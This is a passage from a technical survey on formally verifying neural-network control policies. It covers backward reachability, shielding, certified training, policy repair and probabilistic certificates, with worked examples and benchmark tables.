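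*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) distinguishes backward reachable sets from backprojection sets. The backward reachable set contains the states from which some allowed sequence of actions leads to the target set, while the backprojection set contains the states from which the given policy leads there. To certify a policy, a verifier needs the backprojection set of the unsafe states, and the policy is safe from any initial state outside that set.

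*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) describes a collision example in which backward analysis works better than forward analysis. A robot passes above or below an obstacle, depending on where it starts. Forward analysis encloses both routes in one set, which overlaps the obstacle, so it cannot prove safety. Backward analysis shows that every state leading to a collision lies outside the initial set.

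With disturbances, a state may reach a set without being certain to, and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) separates the states that may reach a set from those that must. Suppose a disturbance can push the state in the running example by up to 0.1 at each step, and the goal is $|x| \leq 0.25$. Every start with $|x| \leq 0.3$ must be in the goal after one step, since $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.25$. A start with $|x|$ as large as 0.7 may get there if the disturbance pushes it toward zero. To prove that a policy reaches a goal, a verifier needs states that must reach it, so its approximation may leave some out but must not add any. A safety proof requires all the states that may reach the unsafe set, so the approximation can include extra states but must not miss any.

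Computing either set is difficult because a network does not run in reverse, and many states can produce the same action. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) addresses this in two stages. It first uses an optimiser to find the lowest and highest values of each state variable among the states from which the closed loop can enter the target set. These bounds form a box containing every such state. The method then searches for the largest part of the box whose forward over-approximation lies entirely inside the target set.

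The second stage fails to certify some valid initial states. Without disturbances, the policy in the running example reaches the goal in one step from every state with $|x| \leq 0.5$. Linear relaxation with $\alpha = 1/2$ bounds the next state by 0.75 times the half-width of the starting interval, so it can confirm this only for $|x| \leq 1/3$. As in forward analysis, splitting the set into smaller pieces gives tighter bounds. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) partitions the set of possible previous states for this reason.

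Forward and backward analysis can also each cover part of the horizon. If the forward set after ten steps lies inside the set of states that must reach the goal in the next ten, every start reaches the goal in 20 steps. The FaBRIC algorithm combines the two analyses to scale better than either alone.

### Hamilton-Jacobi methods

An older approach represents the unsafe starts with a function on a grid. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, applied it to neural policies whose dynamics were also a learned network $\hat f$. Let $l(s)$ be zero or negative in the unsafe set and positive elsewhere. Let $V(s,t)$ be the lowest value of $l$ that the trajectory from $s$ can reach between time $t$ and the end of the horizon, at time zero. Then $V(s,0) = l(s)$, and earlier values follow from a Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

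$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\Big\{0,\; \nabla V \cdot \hat f(s, \pi(s)) - \sum_i \Big|\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_i}\Big|\, d_i \Big\} = 0.$$

The dot product is the rate at which $V$ changes as the state moves under the policy. The sum allows for the worst effect of a model error of up to $d_i$ in each state variable. Taking the minimum with zero means that a trajectory that enters the unsafe set and leaves again still counts as unsafe. When the equation is solved back to time $-T$, the starts with $V \leq 0$ are unsafe for a horizon of $T$, and the rest of the initial set is safe.

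Gupta and Hwang tested nine policies for a ground robot with two obstacles. All nine avoided one obstacle from every start in the initial set but hit the other from at least some starts, and one policy had no safe starts. Training the model on more data or training the policy for longer did not consistently enlarge the safe part of the initial set.

These results are weaker than proofs. Gupta and Hwang set the error limits to three standard deviations of the model's errors on held-out data, but the model's errors could exceed those limits. Tabbara and colleagues note that standard Hamilton-Jacobi solvers generally do not account for the error from the grid, so the computed safe set may contain unsafe initial states.

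### Enumerating the inputs that produce an unsafe action

For a single decision, a verifier can look for every input that makes the policy choose an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues define this set as

$$\Gamma = \{x \in X : f(x) \in Y\},$$

where $X$ is the range of inputs, $f$ is the network and $Y$ is the set of unsafe outputs. Engineers can use it to decide where to collect more training data or to estimate how likely the policy is to meet a bad input. Exact enumeration is #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, not just deciding whether one exists.

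*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods that describe such a set as a list of boxes. The tasks were to enumerate the inputs that lead to one chosen action. Coverage is the share of the true set's volume that the boxes contain, and error is the share of the boxes' volume that lies outside the true set.

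| Task | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VerticalCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VerticalCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VerticalCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
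| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| Lunar Lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| Lunar Lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubins Rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubins Rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

The exact method took almost two hours on VerticalCAS and could not handle the larger networks in the other tasks. PREMAP uses sound bounds, so its boxes contain no wrong inputs, but it missed its 90% coverage target on Dubins Rejoin, an aerospace control task. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe classify boxes by sampling, which is faster, but the boxes they accept contain a few wrong inputs.

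If PREMAP's boxes cover 90% of the unsafe inputs, the other 10% lie outside the boxes, so an input outside them may still be unsafe. To obtain a verified region, an engineer should instead use PREMAP to cover the inputs that lead to safe actions. Every input in the boxes would then have a safe action, and inputs outside them would be undecided.

### The cost of many dimensions

Dividing each axis into ten slices gives 100 cells in two dimensions. The airplane benchmark has 12 state variables, so the same division gives $10^{12}$ cells, and checking them all at one millisecond each would take about 32 years.

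Splitting only the undecided cells saves a lot of work, because most of them lie near the boundary between success and failure. But halving the width of the cells along that boundary doubles their number in two dimensions and multiplies it by $2^{11}$, or 2,048, in 12 dimensions. Tabbara and colleagues split cells this way on a laptop with 18 GB of memory, and their results show how quickly the method reaches its limits.

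| System | State variables | Volume settled | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 97.7% | 292 |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 88.0% | 1,301 |
| Point mass moving in a plane | 4 | 94.3% | 1,910 |
| Car with variable speed and steering angle | 5 | 11.5% | 64 |

The car's result comes from the eighth round of splitting, because the ninth ran out of memory.

Removing variables, such as the cars' absolute positions in cruise control, is often the most effective way to reduce the number of cells. With ten intervals per variable, dropping three of 12 variables cuts $10^{12}$ cells to $10^9$. If all the variables matter, a verifier can choose which axes to divide most finely and check many cells at once, as α,β-CROWN does.

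CLIPPER, the tool that Akinwande and colleagues built, can split the initial set, the range of a state variable at a later step, or on a neuron inside the policy. A split at step 20 may remove slack that would otherwise require thousands of smaller initial cells. However, the two sides of such a split rarely correspond to simple boxes of initial states. If only one side has a proof, it may be unclear which initial states the proof covers, so these later-step and neuron splits are most useful for proving a whole cell.

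### Using a verified region in operation

An engineer can deploy a partly certified policy by starting it only inside its verified region. From other initial states, a backup controller or a separately trained policy has to run instead. When the proof covers whole trajectories, one check of the initial state is enough for the full horizon. The check must allow for sensor error. If readings of $x$ can be off by up to 0.01, a policy with the verified region $|x| \leq 0.875$ should start only when the reading is within 0.865 of zero.

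A proof about single decisions requires a check at every step. One common backup is a shield, a program that checks each proposed action against the specification and replaces any that are unsafe. Running a shield at every step can be slow. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) therefore used verification to find where the policy does not need a shield.

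In Particle World, an agent moves around obstacles to a target. Five of the best policies, chosen from more than 250 trained for this task, had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for each of them. A shield that checked every decision eliminated collisions. It replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions but multiplied computing time by 31 to 40.

To reduce this computation, Corsi and colleagues first used ε-ProVe to divide the inputs into regions that appeared safe and those that did not. They then checked the apparently safe regions with Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, and reclassified any region with a counterexample as unsafe. This left an average of about 60,000 unsafe regions, too many to search quickly at every step, so they used a clustering algorithm to merge them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions contain some safe inputs, so the shield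 runs more often than necessary, but it still runs on every unsafe input.

| Task | Slowdown with shield always on | Steps with guided shield on | Slowdown with guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 29–45% | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 times | 1–62% | 1.5–3.6 times |

The ranges cover five policies per task. For Particle World, verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy, all before deployment. For Mapless Navigation, a robot task, Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step to save time, so those policies have only ε-ProVe's probabilistic guarantee.

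A backup must also take over early enough. Suppose the car with 8 m/s² brakes approaches a wall at 20 m/s and its controller acts every 0.1 seconds. At a gap of 27.5 m, the policy can safely hold that speed for one more step, which leaves 25.5 m. Another step would leave 23.5 m, less than the 25 m the car needs to stop, so the backup has to brake at 25.5 m. The policy may act only if its next action leaves the car in a state from which the backup is still certain to succeed. To check this, the shield needs a model of the dynamics.

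Shielding can also invalidate a return guarantee. When a shield replaces the policy's action with a safe one, which is not necessarily the best safe action, the return certificate no longer covers the resulting trajectory. This can happen even from an initial state whose return guarantee has been proved, if the trajectory passes through a region where the shield is on.

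## Training and repairing policies so that they can be certified

A shield corrects a policy's actions while the policy runs. An engineer can instead change the policy before deployment so that a verifier can prove it safe. Even a policy that never fails may need this change, because whether the verifier succeeds depends on the network's weights as well as its behaviour.

The policy in the running example shows why. Suppose training had produced these weights instead:

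$$u = -8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + 7x.$$

This still equals $-x$ everywhere, so the closed loop halves the state and every test gives the same result as before. But the larger weights on the neurons loosen the linear relaxation. The best slopes gave the exact range for the next state, $[-0.5, 0.5]$, with the original weights, but they give only $[-2, 2]$ with the new ones, and the bound doubles at each later step. Splitting at zero would remove the error here, but no single split would do so for a network with hundreds of such neurons.

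A policy can also be safe by too small a margin to be certified. If the bounds on a drone's position extend 0.2 m beyond the positions it can reach, a verifier can prove safety only for policies that keep at least 0.2 m from every obstacle. Training can tighten the bounds and widen the margin, though a wider margin may reduce the reward.

A policy's test results can be far better than what a verifier can prove about it. Wu and colleagues used five existing safe reinforcement learning methods to train policies for a small drone among moving obstacles. Four of the five policies were safe for 50 steps from more than 99% of sampled starts, but the verifier could prove this for less than 0.1% of the initial regions.

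Some failed proofs do point to real failures. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) ran one million simulations of a drone following a 100-step path near an obstacle and found seven collisions. A test of 1,000 runs would have had less than a 1% chance of finding one.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

Wu and colleagues' method trains a policy until α,β-CROWN can prove that it is safe for the first $K$ steps from every state in the initial set. It starts with a policy from an ordinary safe reinforcement-learning method and divides the initial set into cells. For each cell, the verifier computes a box around the states reachable after $k$ steps. A cost then measures how far this box overlaps the unsafe set. If the unsafe set is an interval $[a, b]$ and the box is $[l, h]$, the cost is

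$$C = \max(h - a,\, 0) \times \max(b - l,\, 0),$$

which is zero when the box lies entirely to one side of the unsafe interval. With an unsafe interval of $[1, 2]$, the box $[0.4, 1.1]$ costs $0.1 \times 1.6 = 0.16$, and the box $[0.4, 0.9]$ costs nothing. The limits of the box are differentiable functions of the policy's weights, so gradient descent can lower the cost by moving the trajectories or by tightening the bounds.

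The full training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \Big[ \sum_{\text{failing cells}} C \;+ \sum_{\text{stored cells}} C \Big].$$

The term $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual loss, which favours high returns and penalises unsafe states on simulated trajectories. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during training to keep the two parts of the loss in proportion. CAROL also trains on a verifier's bounds, but its bounds are on the reward.

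Unrolling the closed loop for fifty steps gives a very deep network with loose bounds, so the method lengthens the horizon one step at a time. In stage $k$, it trains on the cells whose $k$-step box overlaps the unsafe set, until no such cells remain or it reaches a limit on training rounds. By the end of the stage, the policy usually has fairly tight bounds for the earlier steps, which makes the next step easier to bound.

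Training the policy to be safe at step 30 could stop it from being safe at step 10. To prevent this, at the end of each stage the method stores every cell whose box came close to the unsafe set, along with the step where this happened. These cells stay in the loss for all later stages.

Computing gradients through a long horizon also takes a lot of memory. The method splits the horizon into segments, starts each segment from the box at the end of the previous one, and computes gradients only through the last segment. On a lane-following task with a 20-step horizon, this reduced the time for 20 rounds of training from 185.5 to 24.8 seconds. The intermediate boxes can add wrapping error, but training favors weights that keep this error small.

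### Separate policies for different initial regions

After training, some cells may still lack a proof. The method stores the proved cells with the trained policy and groups the remaining cells by type of violation, for example by which obstacle the computed boxes overlap. It fine-tunes a copy of the policy for each group, stores any newly proved cells with that copy, and repeats the process on the rest.

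At run time, the system looks up the initial state and uses the matching policy for the whole episode. The guarantee therefore applies to the collection of policies rather than to any one network. Fine-tuning a new copy can't invalidate an earlier proof, because the earlier policy doesn't change. However, the process may never finish, because if no policy is safe from some initial state, the cell containing that state can never be proved safe.

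Unlike a single continuous network, a lookup table can also change behaviour abruptly between neighbouring initial states, for example by passing an obstacle on the left from one and on the right from the other.

Wu and colleagues needed one policy for lane following, two for a car avoiding obstacles, four for a drone avoiding fixed obstacles, and two for a drone avoiding moving ones. With a single policy, the verifier could prove safety for about 97% of the initial regions in both of these drone tasks, but for only 74.7% in a harder task with a 12-dimensional drone model. With several policies, it could prove safety for every initial region in all three drone tasks.

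### Results on five tasks

Wu and colleagues compared their method with the five existing ones on all five tasks. For each policy, they found the longest horizon for which the verifier could prove safety from every initial state. They also sampled ten million initial states and checked whether the policy stayed safe for a full 500-step episode. The ranges below cover the five existing methods.

| Task | State variables | Steps proved, new method | Steps proved, existing methods | Sampled starts safe for 500 steps, existing methods | Return, new method | Return, existing methods |
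|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 7–8 | 99.9% | 214 | 326–383 |
| Car, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 6–13 | 87.8–94.2% | 401 | 287–393 |
| Drone in a vertical plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 3–14 | 83.4–99.9% | 401 | 339–411 |
| Drone in a vertical plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 2–8 | 99.1–99.6% | 364 | 362–374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 1–4 | 21.3–88.3% | 122 | 79–145 |

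In every task, the new method's policies stayed safe when started from each of the ten million initial states. Wu and colleagues rounded percentages down, so 99.9% means that between one and 10,000 starts failed. The existing methods' short proofs on lane following are therefore due partly to real failures and partly to loose bounds.

The new method clearly lost reward only on lane following, where its return was 44% below that of the best existing method. The reward there depends on staying in the centre of the lane at a target speed. The certified policy may earn less because it drives more slowly, since a slower car moves less at each step and its reachable sets grow more slowly. On the three-dimensional drone, the new method's return was 16% below the best, but each return is an average over only ten episodes, so the difference may be noise. The policy with the best return on that task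 was unsafe from almost 12% of starts.

The proofs cover very little time. The drone models use steps of 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds. Only tests support the claim of safety for the rest of the ten-second episode. In the drone task with moving obstacles, no obstacle moves more than about a third of its width during the second covered by the proof.

The dynamics were also approximated by neural networks, with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons each, and the proofs do not account for the approximation error.

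### Training a certificate with the policy

A guarantee without a time limit needs a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, and training can also enlarge the region that the certificate covers. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* describes a test on a pendulum with a bounded disturbance. Before training, the certified region had an area of 8.2 in the plane of angle and angular velocity. Training only the certificate increased this to 10.8, and training the policy as well increased it to 12.5.

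The region where a certificate fails can be too thin for random samples to hit, so the method uses gradient-based search to find the worst violations and trains on them. Unlike Wu and colleagues' loss, this training doesn't account for how loose the verifier's bounds are. Before training, the search found no violations in a region of area 8.2, and α,β-CROWN certified all of it. After training, the search found none in a region of area 13.1, but α,β-CROWN certified only an area of 12.5, because the trained certificate was a more complex network with looser bounds.

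### Extracting a decision tree

An older approach replaces the network with a policy that is easier to check. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy. Each leaf covers a box of states that all receive the same action, so a solver can handle each box exactly, without relaxing any neurons.

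VIPER repeatedly runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in the states the tree visits, and trains a new tree on all the data so far. Some mistakes matter much more than others, so it samples each state in proportion to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

where $V$ is the network's value and $Q(s, a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ once and then following the network. The difference is the cost of a single worst possible mistake. On the video game Pong, VIPER achieved a perfect score with 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for a similar method without this weighting.

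Bastani and colleagues had no model of the Pong game's dynamics, so they could check only whether small changes to five sampled states would change the tree's action. For a multi-step proof, they built a toy version in which a paddle must keep a bouncing ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample showing that the paddle could oscillate and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail from that start, so the extraction had introduced the fault.

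Either adding a node to the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle removed the fault. With either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed of at least 1. The proof needs to cover only 40 steps, because by then the ball must have returned to the upper half, and the same argument applies again.

The proof for cart-pole was much weaker. It used a linear approximation of the dynamics and showed that the pole stays near upright for ten steps if all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero. The tree had only three nodes and earned the maximum return over 200-step episodes.

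Neither proof required giving up any reward, but the trees can become large on harder tasks. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Bastani and colleagues did not prove anything about that tree's safety. König and colleagues found with their cart-pole trees that using a tree doesn't guarantee a successful proof.

### Repairing only where the proof fails

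Retraining a policy after a failed proof can introduce new faults elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only selected parts of the policy instead. It applies to policies that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. The paper tests it on policies trained by gradient descent and then compiled exactly into digital circuits.

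ReachECO follows boxes of reachable states forward until one leads to a possible violation. It then searches for a different action to take from that box. If every action fails, for example because a car is already too close to stop, ReachECO goes back one step and searches for an action there that leaves a safe way to continue. It keeps going back until it finds one or reaches the initial set.

Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver searches for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs while staying close to the original policy. ReachECO then verifies the closed loop again from the earliest step that the changes could affect. Any policy it returns has a proof, but it may return "unknown" instead.

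In an adaptive cruise-control problem, Kresse and colleagues repaired five policies and proved that they never hit the car ahead from any state in the initial set. That set included about 96% of the situations in which the gap was below 100 and closing but braking could still prevent a collision. The mean return rose from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because the original policies crashed from some starts. When ReachECO was given the states from which a collision was unavoidable, it changed about 8% of the policy's decisions. Retraining on counterexamples with the same information also produced provably safe policies, but changed 97% of their decisions.

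They also certified three policies for spacecraft docking, from an initial region larger than the one on which every tool in the ARCH-COMP competition failed. These are new policies, so the result does not solve the competition's benchmark. The proofs cover the spacecraft's motion until it docks, which takes more than 850 steps.

| Docking policy | Sampled starts in the initial set that were safe before repair | Cells changed | Return before repair | Return after repair |
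|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 3.066 | 3.066 |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 2.994 | 2.994 |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 3.003 | 3.060 |

A third problem involved steering a car around two obstacles. The original policy had no collisions in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible one at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Test trajectories had almost never visited some of these cells. The original policy may have had rare failures there, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose.

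### A small certified controller around a large planner

Some robots plan routes with generative models that have millions of parameters, far too many for these verifiers. Nath and colleagues leave such a planner unverified and certify a small controller that follows its paths.

One method fixes a single path from the planner and uses a network with two layers of eight neurons to steer the robot back whenever it drifts. The verifier has to analyse only this small network and the robot's dynamics along the fixed path. Keeping the network small is important because the reachable sets computed for a planner with 756 neurons grew without limit, even though the simulated trajectories stayed bounded.

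A successful proof guarantees that the robot avoids every obstacle and reaches the goal on time from every start in a box around the beginning of the path, despite any disturbance up to a fixed size. The method stores many certified paths. When the planner proposes a new path, the robot follows the closest stored path instead. To cover a larger initial set, an engineer can divide it into cells and certify a separate path for each.

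For a drone moving in a vertical plane, 78.5% of one planner's paths were safe when the drone executed them directly, and 94.4% were safe with the small controller. Restricting the drone to certified paths raised this to 100%, which was proved for the same initial set. For a drone with 12 state variables, the proof covered 100 steps, or five seconds of flight, and took 36 minutes to compute. Those five seconds are much longer than Wu and colleagues' 0.3 seconds, but the proof covers only one fixed path.

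These planners have no reward, so the drawback is that the robot may not take the path the planner chose. A larger library is more likely to contain a path close to the chosen one. Suppose the planner has probability $p$ of generating such a close path, and all such paths can be certified. Nath and colleagues prove that, without disturbances, $\log(1/\alpha)/p$ sampled paths are enough to include a close one with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. If $p$ is 5%, a 95% chance requires about 60 samples.

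### Switching to a fallback policy

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, combine a learned policy with an existing controller that is reliable but inefficient. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, uses the learned policy when the critic's value estimate exceeds the last recorded estimate by at least $\nu$, and then records the new one. If not, it uses the learned policy with a probability that shrinks over time, and otherwise uses the existing controller.

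The guarantee holds because the learned policy is selected only finitely many times. If the critic's estimate starts at $v_0$ and can never exceed $\bar v$, it can trigger the learned policy at most $(\bar v - v_0)/\nu$ times. The random choices also select the learned policy only finitely often, because their probabilities have a finite sum. Eventually the fallback runs permanently. If the fallback reaches the goal from every state with at least a given probability, the combined policy does too.

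The argument assumes, but does not prove, that the fallback works. It also does not rule out collisions on the way to the goal, because CALF-Wrapper never checks whether the learned policy's actions are safe.

In tests with well-trained policies, combining the two policies often gave higher returns than using either alone. The table shows mean returns over 100 episodes for a setting that relies mostly on the fallback, with the share of episodes that ended at the goal in brackets.

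| Task | Fallback | Learned policy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 (100%) | −341 (77%) | −203 (100%) |
| Cart-pole swing-up | −763 (100%) | −625 (92%) | −481 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −498 (100%) |

With a poorly trained policy, the same setting lowered the underwater vehicle's return to −1,889, almost three times the fallback's loss, but the vehicle still reached the goal every time.

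The basic guarantee also sets no deadline for reaching the goal. In a fourth task, a robot could collect treasure before going to its goal. With a setting that relied more on the learned policy, the robot reached the goal in only 6% of episodes. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, but if it never ended, the random choices alone would select the learned policy about 1,300 times on average.

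## Random dynamics and guarantees from samples

A drone can fly twice from the same initial state under the same policy and crash on only one of the flights, because of a gust of wind. When the dynamics or the policy are random, a verifier often can't prove that failure never happens, so it proves an upper bound on the probability of failure. Engineers also attach probabilities to guarantees when they have tested only a sample of the initial states. Those probabilities account for the untested states rather than for randomness in the dynamics or the policy.

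### Two meanings of "at most 0.1%"

A per-start guarantee limits the chance of failure from each initial state separately:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid s_0) \leq p \quad \text{for every } s_0 \in S_0.$$

The chance here comes from the dynamics, faulty hardware or a policy that picks actions at random. A sampled-start guarantee instead limits the chance of failure when the start itself is drawn from a distribution $p_0$:

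$$P_{s_0 \sim p_0}(\text{failure}) \leq p.$$

It also carries a confidence level, such as 95%, because the test sample may have missed the bad starts by luck.

The earlier policy that goes wrong only between $x = 0.999$ and $x = 1$ shows the difference. Suppose it sends the state to 2 from there and every start in $[-1, 1]$ is equally likely. It then fails from 0.05% of starts, so the sampled-start guarantee "at most 0.1% fail" is true. But it fails every time from $x = 0.9995$, so the per-start guarantee is false for any $p$ below 100%, including 0.1%.

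Conversely, if the chance of failure is at most $p$ from every initial state, then the average chance of failure is at most $p$ under any distribution of initial states.

### Abstraction into a finite model

One way to prove a guarantee for each initial state is to replace the continuous system with a finite one and compute its failure probability. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) does this for controllers with faulty actuators. Its method, MOSAIC, groups states into boxes and splits each box into pieces on which the policy always picks the same action. For each piece and each possible fault, it computes a new box containing all the states that could come next.

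The result is a Markov decision process, a finite model that combines choices with random outcomes. The choice is which piece of the box contains the true state. Since the model doesn't record this, the verifier assumes the worst. Let $\hat p_k(B)$ be the bound on the chance of failing within $k$ steps from box $B$. It equals 1 if $B$ overlaps the failure set. Otherwise $\hat p_0(B) = 0$, and

$$\hat p_k(B) = \max_{\text{pieces of } B} \; \max_{P} \; \sum_{B'} P(B')\,\hat p_{k-1}(B'),$$

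where $P$ ranges over the probabilities that the model allows for the next box. A probabilistic model checker, a program that analyses finite random models, carries out this calculation. The bound for a box applies to every state in it, so the boxes that cover the initial set give a guarantee for every start.

In tests of MOSAIC on a pendulum and a cart-pole, each action had a 0.2 probability of running twice by mistake. MOSAIC took about 50 minutes to bound the pendulum's failure probability over seven steps, and about 30 minutes for the cart-pole. The pendulum model had 225,000 boxes after refinement. The upper bound was zero for part of the pendulum's initial set, so no combination of these faults could cause a failure from there within seven steps.

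MOSAIC assumes that the policy itself is deterministic. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms instead train policies that draw each action from a probability distribution, which varies between states in the same region. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore labels each transition with a range of probabilities. A mixed-integer solver bounds the network's score for each action over a region, and the method converts these bounds into lower and upper probabilities.

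Wide probability ranges make the bound loose. Suppose the model gives a range of 1% to 2% for the probability that a policy takes a fatal action at each step, and the policy otherwise stays in the same box. The bound over seven steps is $1 - 0.98^7$, or 13%, even if the true probability is 1% everywhere and the true risk is 7%. To limit this, the method splits a piece until its range is narrower than a chosen threshold.

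The table shows some of the results for policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons.

| Task | Steps | Shape of the abstract states | Bound on failure | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small initial set | 20 | Boxes | 0 | 1 |
| Bouncing ball, large initial set | 20 | Boxes | 63% | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, large initial set | 20 | Octagons | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Boxes, coarse splitting | 62% | 29 |
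| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons, fine splitting | 3.1% | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Boxes | 5.7% | 69 |

In the bouncing ball example, much of the bound on the probability of failure can come from the abstraction rather than the policy. An analysis using octagons proves that the policy never fails within 20 steps, while one using boxes shows only that the same policy's chance of failure is at most 63%.

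The short horizon matters even more in cruise control. As in the cruise-control proofs without a time limit, the printed starting ranges include states from which a crash is unavoidable, such as 3 m behind the other car and closing at 4 m/s. The 3.1% bound can cover this start only because the crash happens after the seventh step. The horizons in the table were typically the longest the method could handle within a three-hour limit.

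Separate probability ranges for each cell also lose information about neighbouring cells. Suppose noise carries a system into one of two neighbouring cells with a total probability of at least 1/5, but the probability for either cell alone could be zero. A model with a separate range for each cell allows both probabilities to be zero at once, which cannot happen. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) adds ranges for unions of cells to exclude such cases.

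A finite environment needs no abstraction. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, query the policy in every state it can reach, build the resulting Markov chain and use the model checker Storm to compute the exact probability of an event such as a collision. The size of the network has little effect because the method only runs it. In a collision-avoidance task with 15,625 states, this took 22 minutes and gave an 84% chance of collision within 100 steps. Each of their models has a single initial state, so covering a whole initial set requires the probability for every state in it.

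### Supermartingale certificates

For random systems, a certificate can give a guarantee with no time limit, as Lyapunov functions do for deterministic systems. Some certificates are supermartingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value never exceeds the current value, whatever has happened so far. A reach-avoid supermartingale bounds the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe set. Reward martingales use a similar condition to bound the return.

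Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, give the conditions. To prove success with probability at least $\rho$, set $\lambda = 1/(1-\rho)$ and find a continuous function $V$ that is never negative and satisfies

$$V(x) \leq 1 \text{ on the initial set}, \qquad V(x) \geq \lambda \text{ on the unsafe set},$$

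$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \leq V(x) - \epsilon \quad \text{outside the target, wherever } V(x) < \lambda,$$

for some $\epsilon > 0$, where $x'$ is the random next state.

We can see why this works by stopping each trajectory when it reaches the target or when $V$ reaches $\lambda$, whichever comes first. Until then, $V$ falls by at least $\epsilon$ per step on average. Since $V$ starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below zero, the trajectory stops after at most $1/\epsilon$ steps on average. The average of $V$ when it stops is still at most 1. If a fraction $q$ of trajectories stop with $V \geq \lambda$, this average is at least $q\lambda$, so $q \leq 1/\lambda = 1-\rho$. All the others reach the target safely.

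We can add gusts to the running example to try this out. At each step, a gust pushes the state by 2 to the right with probability 1%, and by 2 to the left with probability 1%. The target is $|x| \leq 0.4$ and the unsafe set is $|x| \geq 2$. Take $V(x) = x^2$. The gusts average zero and their average square is 0.08, so

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')] = 0.25x^2 + 0.08.$$

Outside the target, this is at least 0.04 less than $x^2$. $V$ is at most 1 on the initial set $[-1, 1]$ and at least 4 on the unsafe set, so the policy succeeds with probability at least 75% from every initial state.

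The true worst-case chance of failure is about 2%, far below the certificate's bound of 25%. A trajectory from $x = 1$ needs only two steps to reach the target, and one gust in the wrong direction at either step causes failure. The bound is loose because $x^2$ is a poor approximation of the failure probability. A tighter certificate would have to resemble that probability more closely, which is why researchers train neural networks as certificates.

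### Checking and tightening the certificates

The verifier in Badings and colleagues' method checks the conditions on a grid of cells. At each grid point, it bounds the expected value of $V$ at the next state by splitting the noise into cells and taking the highest $V$ in each. It then requires a decrease large enough to ensure that the expected value of $V$ also falls from every other state in that point's cell. The required margin is proportional to the cell's width and to $V$'s Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which $V$ can change.

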